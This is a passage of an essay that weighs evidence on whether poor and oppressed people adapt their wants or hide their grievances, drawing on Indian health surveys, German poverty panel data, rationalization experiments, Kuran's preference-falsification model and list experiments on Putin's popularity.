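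| State | High blood pressure by measurement | Reported a diagnosis | Measured cases that went unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| Karnataka | 41% | 16% | 74% |
| Punjab | 54% | 20% | 75% |
| Rajasthan | 47% | 3% | 94% |

Bihar wasn't in the survey, but Rajasthan, another northern state with little reported illness, is a good substitute. Reported high blood pressure was eleven times as common in Kerala as in Rajasthan, but when blood pressure was measured, high readings were more common in Rajasthan. This is the best support for Sen's reading of the state figures because the reports and measurements cover the same people and the same disease, unlike life expectancy and general reports of illness.

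Even Kerala's totals match partly by coincidence. More than half of its people with high readings reported no diagnosis, while 28% of those with normal readings did report one. Some of that 28% were presumably taking medicine that worked.

These figures also show that reporting no diagnosis of high blood pressure is weak evidence of having normal blood pressure. Across the four states, 87% of people with normal readings reported no diagnosis, and so did 77% of people with high readings. The likelihood ratio is 0.87 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.13. For a person in this sample, the chance of having normal blood pressure is 57% before she is asked and only 60% after she reports no diagnosis.

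This under-reporting isn't evidence that people had got used to being ill, because high blood pressure often has no symptoms and people who have never had it measured may not know they have it. The question was also about a diagnosis, so someone who had never seen a doctor could truthfully answer no. Such under-reporting can also occur without poverty. Onur and Velamuri note that researchers in England found about as much of it for high blood pressure.

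Lung disease is closer to what Sen has in mind, because people can feel breathless without seeing it as a problem, as the shipyard workers with asbestosis did. In the sample, 4% reported chronic lung disease, while 43% of those with valid breathing tests had results that indicated it. But only 577 people had valid tests, and Onur and Velamuri treat this result with caution.

*Differential health reporting error among older adults in India* (Choi, Basu and colleagues, 2023) used later data from the full national survey of 2017–18 to study 64,866 people aged 45 and over. Among those with high blood pressure, people with no schooling were 16.6 percentage points more likely to report not having it than people who had finished middle or high school. Seeing doctors less often seems to explain little of this difference, which was still 15.9 points after the study allowed for health insurance, hospital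 stays and whether the person had visited a health facility in the past year. People with no schooling may have had worse doctors, or they may not have understood or remembered what the doctors told them.

The results for depression were different. Interviewers asked whether a professional had diagnosed it, and also asked ten screening questions about recent symptoms. Very few people at any level of education reported a diagnosis, but about half of those with no schooling had enough symptoms to count as possibly depressed, compared with about 30% of those with graduate degrees. These people had noticed how they felt and told interviewers who asked, even without a diagnosis. An official who counted only diagnoses would have thought that hardly anyone was depressed, and would have missed that symptoms were more common among the least educated.

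### How both patterns can hold

Unschooled people report more illness than educated people do, even though they are more likely to miss an illness when they have one. This can happen if unschooled people are ill often enough, because the number of reports depends on both how many people are ill and how many of them report it.

The same reasoning can explain why people in Kerala report more illness than people in Bihar. The invented figures below describe one state with good schools and clinics and another with bad ones.

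| Group | Ill | Share of the ill who report it | Reported illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-served state, schooled | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Well-served state, unschooled | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Badly served state, schooled | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Badly served state, unschooled | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Within each state, unschooled people report more illness than schooled people, as Subramanian and colleagues found. They are also less likely to report an illness they have, as Choi and colleagues found for blood pressure. Suppose 80% of people in the well-served state went to school, and 40% in the badly served one. Then 18% of people in the well-served state are ill and 13.8% report illness, while in the badly served state 42% are ill and 9% report it.

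The example works because living in a well-served state has much more effect than a person's own schooling on whether they notice what is wrong. This is plausible, because an unschooled woman in Kerala may have a clinic nearby and neighbours who know what diabetes is, while an educated man in Bihar may have neither.

*Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) offers some support for this. Chen and Mahal used survey data on about 34,000 people aged 60 and over, who rated their own health and answered questions about hospital stays, chronic diseases and disabilities. They tested whether people in similar condition by these indicators rated their health the same way. Women in similar condition rated their health differently depending on the region they lived in. Within regions, education made little difference.

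However, if unschooled people have to be somewhat sicker than educated people before they move down a rating, and the extra amount is the same at every step, Chen and Mahal's method can't distinguish this from unschooled people really being in better health. So the results don't show that education has no effect on how people judge their health.

If this explanation is right, reports of illness can be useful for comparing places within a state but misleading for comparing states. An official who wanted to know which of Bihar's districts most needed a clinic might learn something by asking people there about illness. If she used the same question to divide money between Bihar and Kerala, she would send too much to Kerala. Ignoring poor people's reports altogether would also be a mistake, because they do report a great deal of illness.

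There is also some evidence on whether poor people stop minding ill health. In *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023) asked 2,311 adults in five Indian states to imagine various states of health and say how many years in perfect health would be as good as ten years in each. Someone who answers "seven" is willing to give up three years of life to avoid that condition. If poverty taught people not to mind ill health, poor people should have been willing to give up fewer years, but Jyani and colleagues found no clear difference between rich and poor. People who were ill themselves rated the same conditions as worse than healthy people did. One would expect the opposite if they had got used to being ill.

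This is limited evidence against a general habit of resignation among the poor. A person may dislike severe pain in an imaginary case and still take her own backache for granted. Another 301 people asked to be left out because they hadn't understood the exercise, and they may well have had less schooling than the rest. The answers also varied between states, so where people live seems to affect how much they mind ill health as well as whether they notice it.

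### Seeing a problem for others but not for oneself

People can also notice that something is wrong for their group but fail to see that it is wrong for them. The social psychologist Faye Crosby found this among working women in a Boston suburb (*Relative Deprivation and Working Women*, 1982). The women earned less than men in comparable jobs and knew that employers discriminated against women, but they reported little discrimination against themselves.

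Neither ignorance of the general problem nor low expectations for women as a group can explain this. One possible explanation is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. Suppose the men in an office earn $80 to $120 a day and average $100, while the women average $90. A woman who earns $90 can probably find a man who earns less, and a man who earns more may have been there longer. The unfairness shows up only when someone compares the averages, which no employee is likely to have.

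Some of the women may also have suspected unfair treatment but not wanted to believe it of a boss they liked, or to accuse him in front of an interviewer. We can't tell from Crosby's finding how many felt this way, but those who kept a suspicion to themselves had still noticed the problem. Either way, an office that accepted complaints only about a person's own treatment would have received few from these women, even though many could have described what was wrong.

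## Do people want less when they can have less?

Wanting things to be different is the second of the four links between a bad condition and a recorded complaint. Few researchers have directly measured whether deprivation weakens that desire. Most ask people how satisfied they are, but a person's satisfaction rating can rise while they still want the same things just as much.

Suppose a tenant rates her damp flat 4 out of 10 when she moves in. Five years later she rates it 7, although the flat hasn't changed. She may feel better, because she no longer notices the smell. She may want less, because she has given up on dry flats and now compares hers with other damp ones. Or she may be using the numbers differently. For example, after visiting a friend whose roof leaks into the kitchen, she may save the low numbers for flats like that. The damp could still upset her as much as ever, and she would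 still move out if she could.

Other questions can help to separate these explanations. Asking her at random moments how she feels would show whether her mood had improved, and asking how much extra rent she would pay for a dry flat would show whether she still wanted one. To check how she uses the numbers, an interviewer could describe an imaginary flat with black mould and ask her to rate it at the start and again five years later. If that rating rises from 3 to 6, the rise in her rating of her own flat may only reflect a change in what she means by the numbers. This check is imperfect, because someone who has come to expect less of flats in general would also rate the imaginary one higher.

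### Staying poor

Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, raise the same worry about poor people's ratings of their lives. After a setback such as a large loss of income, people may gradually reinterpret the answer scale, and their scores would then recover even if they felt no better. Clark and his colleagues first checked whether scores recover at all.

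The study used data on 53,867 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel between 1985 and 2012. The panel interviews the same households every year and asks people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The study counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. It compared each person's ratings while poor with their ratings at other times, so it didn't matter if some people always gave high ratings.

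People with incomes just below the poverty line rated their lives 0.14 points lower than they did when they weren't poor. For people with half that income, the difference was 0.35 points, about as large as the drop after separating from a spouse. To look for adaptation, Clark and colleagues grouped the ratings by how long the person had been poor, using 8,115 spells of poverty that they could follow from the start.

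| Time since becoming poor | Life satisfaction compared with before |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | −0.23 |
| 1–2 years | −0.25 |
| 2–3 years | −0.22 |
| 3–4 years | −0.25 |
| 4–5 years | −0.27 |
| 5 years or more | −0.21 |

If people had adapted, these figures would have shrunk towards zero, but they hardly moved. Women who had been poor for five years or more recovered somewhat, to −0.13, but the recovery came from women who were at least 60 when they became poor. Some of them may have been getting over a husband's death rather than getting used to poverty. Satisfaction with income, housing and work did not recover, and if anything drifted down as poverty went on.

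The people who adapt best may also be the quickest to find work and escape poverty, in which case the later figures would describe only those who adapt badly. Clark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the people who stayed poor for more than four years. This group's satisfaction was 0.30 points down in the first year and 0.28 points down after five, so people leaving poverty early don't seem to explain the result. The researchers can't rule out the opposite bias, in which the people who become most miserable stop answering the survey.

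Flat ratings are more informative than a recovery would have been, because feeling better, wanting less and rating more generously would all normally push ratings up. The lack of a rise is evidence against all three, though not conclusive, since something else could have pushed ratings down at the same time. Ratings stayed flat when the analysis allowed for people's incomes falling further below the poverty line, but someone who lives on the same low income for five years may also run out of savings and then need to replace a broken washing machine. If her life got harder while she was getting used to poverty, the two changes could cancel out.

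The study would also miss any adaptation that happened quickly. Interviews took place early in the year and asked about the previous year's income, so many people had probably been poor for months before they gave their first rating in poverty. The drop was lasting but modest, at 0.23 points, or about an eighth of the standard deviation of the ratings.

According to Clark and colleagues, Di Tella and co-workers analysed the same German survey in 2010 and found that people adapted completely to changes in income within four years. The two results seem to conflict, perhaps because most of those changes were not falls into poverty. But Clark and colleagues found that people didn't seem to adapt to ordinary falls in income either while they lasted, though these were only about half as bad as poverty. Perhaps people get used to gains in income more readily than to losses.

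The omission that matters most for Sen's argument is that Clark and colleagues dropped spells of poverty that had begun before the survey first reached a person, because they couldn't tell how long those spells had lasted. The people they followed had usually been better off before, and their real income fell by more than 40% on average when they became poor. Jayamma, who worked at the brick kiln, had no better job to look back on. The results were similar regardless of how educated a person's father was, which is some evidence that a poor childhood doesn't make poverty easier to bear, but few German childhoods resemble Jayamma's. The study is therefore good evidence that people who become poor in a rich country continue to mind it, but weak evidence about people who have always been poor.

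### Satisfaction in Calcutta

Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001), in *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, studied people more like the people Sen had in mind. They interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, worked in brothels or slept on the streets. On average, these people were slightly dissatisfied with their lives as a whole but satisfied with most parts of them.

*Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012), a blog post, quotes figures from the book *Authentic Happiness*. On a scale from 1 to 3, where 2 is neutral, the poor of Calcutta rated their lives 1.93, while students at the city's university rated theirs 2.43. The poor gave higher ratings to particular parts of their lives, with 2.50 for family, 2.40 for friends and 2.55 for food. The lowest of these ratings was 2.12, for income.

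So these people were less satisfied than better-off ones, and a survey of life satisfaction would have shown an official that something was wrong. But if the official had then asked about food and income to find out what, people would have said that they were, on the whole, content with both. The rating for food is the kind of answer that Sen worries about. It may also be accurate, since a sex worker with a steady income may eat well, but the interviewers didn't check what people ate.

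The high ratings for family and friends need no such explanation, because a poor person can have a loving family. Biswas-Diener writes in *It's Bliss In Belgachia* that even the sex workers, many of whom had bad childhoods and dismal working conditions, often found comfort in their children and peers. They may have been satisfied because some things in their lives were good, not because they had stopped minding the bad things. Poor people in Nicaraguan cities later answered the same questions similarly.

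In a second study, *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, Biswas-Diener and Diener interviewed 186 homeless people on the streets of Calcutta, in California and in a tent camp in Portland, Oregon. Average life satisfaction was positive in Calcutta and slightly negative in both American groups. If people learned to be content simply by being homeless, the Americans should have been content too.

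Several things could explain the difference. Pavement dwellers in Calcutta may live near relatives and friends, while homeless Americans have often lost touch with theirs. The pavement dwellers may also compare themselves with their very poor neighbours, which would be closer to adaptation. Or the word "satisfied" may be less demanding in one language than in another. Both studies relied on a single interview with each person, so they can't show whether anyone's ratings had risen over time. They also measured satisfaction, which leaves open whether a man who is content with his food would choose a better meal if offered one.

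### What people aim for

Survey questions about what people hope to do or have can get closer to their wants. In *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets*, Burchardt (2009) used answers to such questions from the 1970 British Cohort Study, which has followed people born in Britain that year. In 1986, when they were 16, they were asked about the education and jobs they hoped for. Burchardt compared their answers with signs of disadvantage, such as an unemployed father, money problems at home, poor housing or low achievement at school.

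Teenagers from disadvantaged backgrounds were less likely to aim for further education or a professional job. LibreTexts reports that even among those who had good enough exam results to stay in full-time education, earlier deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. The pattern is clear, but one of the regressions behind it covers only 706 young people.

The cohort answered questions again ten years later, and Burchardt found that those with more modest goals at 16 were more likely to have reached them. Suppose one girl wanted to be a doctor and became a nurse, while another wanted a job in a shop and got one. Judged by whether they achieved their goals, the second girl has done better. She also has less to complain about, although she may have had fewer chances from the start. Burchardt concludes that anyone assessing people's freedom should look at the options people had when they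 formed their goals, as well as when they pursue them.

The data don't show that disadvantaged teenagers had ever wanted more. Someone who never considered university hasn't downgraded it, so she isn't like Elster's fox. She may not know anybody who went, or she may have heard about it and preferred to earn money with her friends. Teenagers' answers may also mix hopes with forecasts. A boy who says he will work in a garage may be saying what he thinks is realistic, and he might still gladly accept a place at medical school. Enoch's would-be composer, who chose philosophy because she lacked the talent for music, would seem to have an adaptive preference in a survey that asked only about her plans.

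Barr and Clark (2010), in *Do the poor adapt to low income, minimal education and ill-health?*, asked about needs instead of plans. People's estimates of the income necessary to get by and to live well rose with their own incomes and with the incomes of those around them. We would expect this if poor people had learned to want less, but people may also really need more income in a richer place, where rents are higher and children need a phone to keep up with their classmates. Health didn't follow the same pattern, since people surrounded by illness aspired to better health. That fits the finding in five Indian states that people who were ill minded the same conditions more than healthy people did.

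David Clark reviewed the evidence in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* (2009) and concluded that adaptation is not ubiquitous, and that where it does happen it seems to be far less damaging than philosophers describe. LibreTexts quotes his verdict that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only "limited support" and is "not always easy to interpret". The German results have since strengthened his case. But his conclusion is about how common adaptation is, and it could still hold if a small group of people had adapted almost completely. Surveys are badly suited to finding such a group, because in a table of averages its members look the same as people who are simply content.

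### When an outcome becomes likely

Without an experiment, it is hard to tell adaptation from wishful thinking. In one survey before the 1980 American presidential election, the correlation between liking a candidate and expecting him to win was about 0.5, but people may have expected him to win because they liked him. An experimenter can change what people expect and see whether their attitudes follow.

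In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) ran two studies to determine whether the likelihood of an outcome affects how desirable people find it, or the reverse. Shortly before the 2000 presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans, varied how likely each candidate seemed to win, and asked how desirable a Bush or Gore victory would be. In the second study, 203 students rated a large or small tuition increase or cut that had a low, medium or high chance of happening.

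When people cared about an outcome, they rated it as more desirable the more likely it seemed, whether they had hoped for it or feared it. Democrats and Republicans both viewed a candidate more favorably when that candidate seemed more likely to win, even one from the other party. Students who faced a large change in fees responded similarly. When people cared little about the outcome, its likelihood made no clear difference to their ratings.

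The condition that people must care about the outcome may explain why earlier experiments had mixed results. Kay and colleagues describe a 1991 study in which students listed the good and bad consequences of various events, such as a rise in ticket prices for big sports matches. Making the events seem more likely had no effect on their answers. In a 1982 lottery experiment, people who thought they had little chance of winning valued the prize less, but only if it was large. The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after these results were known.

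If it is right, people may be most inclined to accept the things that affect them most. An official could then receive plenty of complaints about ticket prices and fewer than she should about something that matters more. That is a large extrapolation from a questionnaire about fees, and other theories predict the opposite. According to reactance theory, people want something more when someone threatens to take it away. Elster himself had suggested with the economist George Loewenstein that people dread bad events more as they become likelier, which doesn't fit the students' more favorable view of a fee rise.

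The experiments also don't show that people's preferences reversed. Suppose a Republican first rates a Bush victory 8 and a Gore victory 2, then rates them 7 and 3 after reading that Gore will probably win. He now minds a Gore victory less, but he still prefers Bush and will still vote for him. On Baber's definition of a preference, his preference hasn't changed. He may also have used the scale differently the second time, giving the likely winner a 3 to express that the result would be bearable.

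In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) compared people's attitudes in the days just before and just after three changes took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new restrictions on smoking in Ontario, and Donald Trump's inauguration as president. In each case, people rationalized the change more once it was in force. They had known it was coming, so the difference was not a reaction to the news. Laurin preregistered one of the three studies, which means she publicly recorded her plan before collecting the data and couldn't adjust it afterwards to suit the results.

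Laurin explains in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (Association for Psychological Science) that when something people expected actually happens, they immediately look for ways to feel better about it. The speed makes it harder to say that they had learned to value the change. In the first few days of San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, residents can't have learned much about life without them, though they may have found the ban less of a nuisance than they feared.

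Laurin couldn't randomly assign people to live under a ban. An inauguration also brings speeches and news coverage that may affect people's attitudes, though she reports evidence against some alternative explanations. A comparison over a few days can't show whether the effect lasts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* mentions that support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after the Supreme Court recognized them in *Roe v. Wade*, while the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage made less difference. Much else can change opinions in a year, so these cases are weaker evidence than Laurin's.

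The same article predicts that drivers in New York will take a slightly more favourable view of a charge for entering central Manhattan once it is in force, however it affects their journeys. But if support rose, it might be because the traffic had improved. To distinguish this from rationalization, a city council could compare drivers whose journeys had become quicker with drivers who were paying the charge but whose journeys were no quicker. A similar rise in support among the second group would look more like rationalization.

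The experiments show that expecting something can change how much people say they want it, which a survey of contented people can't establish. But most participants were facing a disappointment, such as a president they didn't want or a larger bill, and researchers didn't follow them for years. The Germans who became poor had strong reason to rationalize their situation and apparently didn't. This may be because people can easily think better of an abstract outcome like an election, while people who are hungry or can't pay their bills keep noticing what they lack.

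### When an option opens

If people want less because they think they can't have more, showing them that more is possible should make them want more. The best test comes from India, where a 1993 law reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. Because the selection was random, villages with and without reserved seats should have been similar beforehand, so later differences are probably due to the women leaders.

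Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012), used 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages to find out what parents wanted for their children and what the children wanted for themselves. In villages that had never had a seat reserved for a woman, people had higher ambitions for boys than for girls. Where the seat had been reserved for two election cycles, this gap was about a third smaller among adolescents. It was also smaller among parents, but by less.

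The gap between boys' and girls' schooling in those villages had also disappeared, and girls spent less time on household chores. Neither result would follow if people had simply learned to give interviewers more modern answers or changed how they used an answer scale. The study found no sign that young women's job opportunities had improved, so Beaman and colleagues think the leaders mainly acted as role models. The leaders may also have affected girls in practical ways, such as by improving the water supply so that girls had less to carry.

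This is stronger evidence than Nussbaum's conversations in Andhra Pradesh, since she had no similar villages for comparison. It doesn't settle the dispute between Elster and Baber, because parents may have started to want careers for their daughters again, or may have wanted them all along and only now seen that a village might accept them. Either way, an interviewer who asked before the reservation what girls hoped for would have concluded that girls wanted less than boys did.

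Unlike the fox in the fable, who had already tried for the grapes, many of the girls in the experiment were too young to have tried for anything. Their low hopes may have come from their parents, who had learned what to expect for a daughter long before she was born. If so, the person whose wants adapted may have been a girl's grandmother, and looking for a moment when the girl herself gave up would miss most of the problem.

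## How often does silence hide a grievance?

A tenant who hates the mould in her bedroom may still tell her landlord that the flat is lovely because she thinks complaining would do her more harm than good. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's preferences because of social or political pressure. Unlike someone whose wants have adapted, she knows she wants the mould gone and could ask for that as soon as it was safe.

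People who hide their views may stay silent or go further and profess views they don't hold. In a 1978 essay, the Czech dissident Václav Havel describes a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among his vegetables. The greengrocer doesn't care about the message and only wants the authorities to leave him alone. An official who counted such signs would learn how many shopkeepers were obedient, but couldn't tell which of them believed in communism.

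### One tenant's change of mind

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, models an ordinary person who must side in public with either the government or the opposition. Her private preference, x, is the position she would take in a secret ballot. It runs from 0, wholly for the government, to 1, wholly for the opposition. Each side rewards its supporters, and the reward grows with the side's share of support. She also suffers for saying what she doesn't believe, and suffers more the further it is from x. If she expects a share S of people to side with the opposition, she compares two sums:

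Side with the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Side with the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

Here f and F are the rewards the two sides give, N is the value she puts on her integrity, and all three rise with the number in brackets. She ignores how much better off she would be under a new government, because her choice alone could not bring one about.

Suppose, for simplicity, that f, F and N each multiply the number in brackets by ten. A woman with x = 0.9 who expects nobody else to speak gets 10 + 1 = 11 from siding with the government and 0 + 9 = 9 from opposing it, so she keeps quiet. If she expects a tenth of the people to speak, both sums come to 10. Assuming she speaks when the sums are equal, she speaks whenever S is at least 1 − x. Granovetter (1978) had already called such a figure a threshold. In his work on riots, it is the proportion of a group that a person would have to see join before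 joining too.

The same numbers apply to a block of ten tenants, where siding with the landlord means keeping quiet. A tenant with x = 0.9 complains only after one other tenant has, and a tenant with x = 0.7 only after three others have.

| | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints each tenant waits for | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Tenants who privately side against the landlord | 5 | 10 |
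| Complaints at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Complaints after one tenant's threshold falls from 1 to 0 | 10 | 2 |

At first both blocks are silent, because nobody will go first. Then, in each block, the mould gives a tenant's child bronchitis, and the tenant becomes angry enough to complain alone. In Block A, her neighbour joins because one person has complained, the next tenant joins because two have, and so on until all ten have complained. In Block B, her neighbour also joins, but the other eight will each complain only after three people have, so they stay silent.

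So Block A, where only half the tenants are discontented, produces ten complaints, while the block where everyone is discontented produces two. The last four tenants to complain in Block A would privately rather side with the landlord, but by then it is awkward not to complain. Kuran makes a similar point about Iran, where many of the Shah's supporters switched to Ayatollah Khomeini's side as it became clear who would win. A sudden rush of complaints can therefore exaggerate discontent as much as the earlier silence hid it.

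The landlord couldn't predict any of this without knowing his tenants' thresholds, which they have good reason to hide. The tenants can't predict it either. Kuran told Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that the first person to criticise a regime doesn't know whether there will be a second, and the second doesn't know whether there will be a third. Before a Tunisian street vendor started the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire, tens of others had set themselves on fire without starting an uprising.

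### East Germany in 1989

Kuran's April 1989 article collected examples of revolutions that had surprised almost everybody. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see the revolution in Russia. A CIA study in September 1977 concluded that the Shah's position was very secure, 16 months before he fled. Even Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah would fall. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

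The Berlin Wall opened seven months after the article came out. Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, argues that Eastern Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that they misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. According to Utopia You Are Standing In It's *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991*, which summarises the article, they feared punishment and had to support the regime publicly. They also didn't know how many others felt as they did.

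Demonstrations could correct that ignorance. People in Leipzig marched on Mondays, and on 9 October the police let about 70,000 of them pass. Onlookers learned that many others were discontented and that marching had become safer. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied five cycles of these protests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reports her conclusion that this sort of learning from other people's actions helps to explain the collapse.

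Kuran persuaded the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, to ask East Germans between 17 February and 15 March 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% said they had expected it but not so quickly, and 76% said it had come as a complete surprise. The true share who expected it may have been lower, since people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they foresaw it.

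The surprise fits Kuran's theory, but it would also fit a rapid change in what people privately wanted. An East German who had been fairly loyal in the spring could have lost faith over the summer as her neighbours left through Hungary. To tell these explanations apart, we would need a record of private opinion from before the protests. Kuran also chose regimes that fell, so his cases show that silence can hide a great deal of discontent, but not how often it does. A dictatorship that stays quiet for fifty years may have as many hidden opponents as East Germany had, arranged like the tenants of Block B, or it may have hardly any.

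In other surveys from 1990, the sociologist Opp found that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. This casts doubt on the assumption in Kuran's model that they ignored the outcome when deciding whether to march. Some people may therefore have stayed home because they thought the protests would fail. Many English renters who decided not to complain also doubted that it would work. But the protesters answered the surveys after they had won, so they may have remembered being more confident than they were.

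### Do quiet people know what they want?

Kuran's model takes private preferences as given. Steven Lukes thinks this leaves out the most effective way to keep people quiet, which is to shape what they want. He described this as the supreme exercise of power. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argues that a powerful group can win an open dispute, keep an issue off the agenda, or leave people with no grievance to raise.

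John Gaventa looked for this kind of power in the Clear Fork Valley in Appalachia for his 1980 book *Power and Powerlessness*. A British-owned company held most of the land and the coal beneath it. The residents were poor, yet for long periods few challenged the company. Gaventa attributes their quiet to repeated defeats, arguing that each one made people more likely to expect another, until many no longer treated their situation as something they could dispute. Local miners even kept backing a corrupt union leadership when reformers challenged it in 1969.

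Gaventa's evidence is a history of one valley, and fear could explain much of the silence there. A family living in a company house risked eviction if it complained, and a miner risked his job. Gaventa accepts that fear mattered and thinks it combined with resignation. People who never take part in politics because it is dangerous get little practice in working out what they want from it.

The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott reads this sort of quiet differently. From 1978 to 1980 he spent about two years in a Malaysian rice-growing village where combine harvesters were taking work from the poor. The poor were polite to the landowners in public but mocked them as misers in private, and some stole rice or worked slowly. Groups of women tried to avoid transplanting rice for farmers who hired the machines. Scott reported this in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) and extended the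 argument to slaves, serfs and others in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He uses the term "hidden transcript" for what subordinates say when their rulers can't hear them.

One of his examples is Aggy, an enslaved cook in the American South. Her master beat her daughter in front of her, and Aggy said nothing. As soon as he left the kitchen, she told the family's governess, a white woman from New England, of the day when God would punish the masters. If the governess had left the room with him, she would have described a quiet and submissive cook in her memoirs.

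Scott distinguishes two claims about subordinate people. The stronger claim is that they believe their subordination is just. The weaker claim is that they merely think it is unavoidable. He rejects both, partly because oppressed people have often imagined a world in which the powerful and the powerless change places. But he allows exceptions. People may accept a low position if they expect to hold a higher one later, as younger people in some societies do. They may also have no hidden transcript if their rulers keep them apart from one another and watch them closely.

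Scott gives good evidence against the idea that quiet people never see anything wrong, but weaker evidence about what most of them think, because the surviving records over-represent people who said something memorable. The poor villagers also often complained that landowners had broken the customary rules, and a person can be furious that her landlord is stingy without ever having thought that tenants might own the land.

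The two readings are difficult to tell apart by what people do once they are free to act. Lukes takes the fact that low-caste Indians converted to other religions when they had the chance as a sign that they would have rejected the caste system earlier if they could. Kuran applied his model to the same system and attributed its persistence to pressure to conform in public. The conversions also fit Scott's reading, because people who had always hated the system would have left when they could.

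What people say in private before anything changes is better evidence. If Scott is right, they should already be telling their grievances to someone they trust, while on Lukes's view they may not feel any. An outsider who hears no grievances may not have earned their trust, so it would help to change one thing at a time. Suppose the flats on two estates are damp. A housing charity guarantees that tenants on the first can't lose their homes for complaining, and takes tenants on the second to see dry flats at the same rent. If complaints rise on the first estate, those tenants probably knew what they wanted and were afraid to ask. If complaints rise only on the second, the tenants there had probably not thought of damp as avoidable.

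The two explanations may also apply to different generations of the same family. Kuran argues elsewhere that preference falsification distorts public discussion, which then affects what people privately want. A mother who hates the damp but never mentions it may raise a daughter who thinks all bedrooms smell like that.

### List experiments

Pollsters can't learn how many people are hiding their views by asking them directly. A list experiment lets people answer without revealing their individual views.

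Suppose a pollster randomly divides 2,000 people into two equal groups. She reads the first group three statements: "I own a bicycle", "I drink tea every day" and "I have a brother". Each person tells her how many are true, but not which ones, and the average is 1.5. The second group hears the same three statements and a fourth, "I am content with the government", and the average is 2.2. Bicycles, tea and brothers should be about equally common in both groups, so the extra 0.7 comes from the fourth statement, and about 70% of people are content. If 90% say they are content when she asks them directly, roughly 20% of the population may be pretending.

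Nobody can tell whether a person who answers "two" is content. The protection fails for a discontented person in the second group who has no bicycle or brother and doesn't like tea, because answering "none" reveals her discontent. The method is also imprecise, since random differences between the groups in how many people own bicycles affect the result.

In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used several list experiments in early 2015 to estimate support for the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. In one, people who heard the names of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while people who heard the same names and Putin's supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% who said so when asked directly. With about 1,600 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the list estimate ran from 70% to 91%, so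 the gap could easily be due to chance.

The researchers repeated the exercise from late 2020 to mid-2022 and found a much larger gap. By then the authorities had poisoned and jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and falsification would have been an obvious explanation. But *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) also reports placebo experiments, which used the same method to ask about people whom Russians have little reason to fear discussing, including the late leaders Fidel Castro of Cuba and Leonid Brezhnev of the Soviet Union.

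| Person and date | Support when asked directly | Support by list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | −5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | −9 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | −22 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% | −23 and −21 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | −22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | −21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | −14 |

The result for Brezhnev is more likely due to artificial deflation than to a fifth of Russians pretending to like him. Artificial deflation is a tendency to undercount the items on a list, and it gets worse as the list gets longer. If it affected Putin's figures as much as Brezhnev's, Putin's real support in June 2021 was close to what people told pollsters. In June 2022 the gap between direct answers and the list estimate was seven points larger for Putin than for Castro, so some people may have falsely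 claimed to support Putin. But when the other items on the list were everyday statements instead of politicians, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. The undercounting may differ between politicians, and if it does, subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's would not be a good measure of falsification. Other researchers asked about voting for Putin rather than approving of him and generally found more falsification.

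The results for Navalny, by contrast, suggest that some Russians hid their support for him. In March 2021, 22% of people said directly that they supported him, and the list estimate was 23%. If lists undercounted his supporters as they undercounted Brezhnev's, his real support was well above 22%. So people may have been honest about liking the president but afraid to say that they also liked his opponent.

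A list experiment can't reveal the views of people who refuse to take part. Only 43% to 54% of those approached in the later Russian surveys cooperated, and frightened people may have been especially likely to refuse. IStories (2024), a Russian investigative outlet, reports that 85–87% of respondents approved of Putin in 2024, but that figure also excludes anyone who wouldn't answer.

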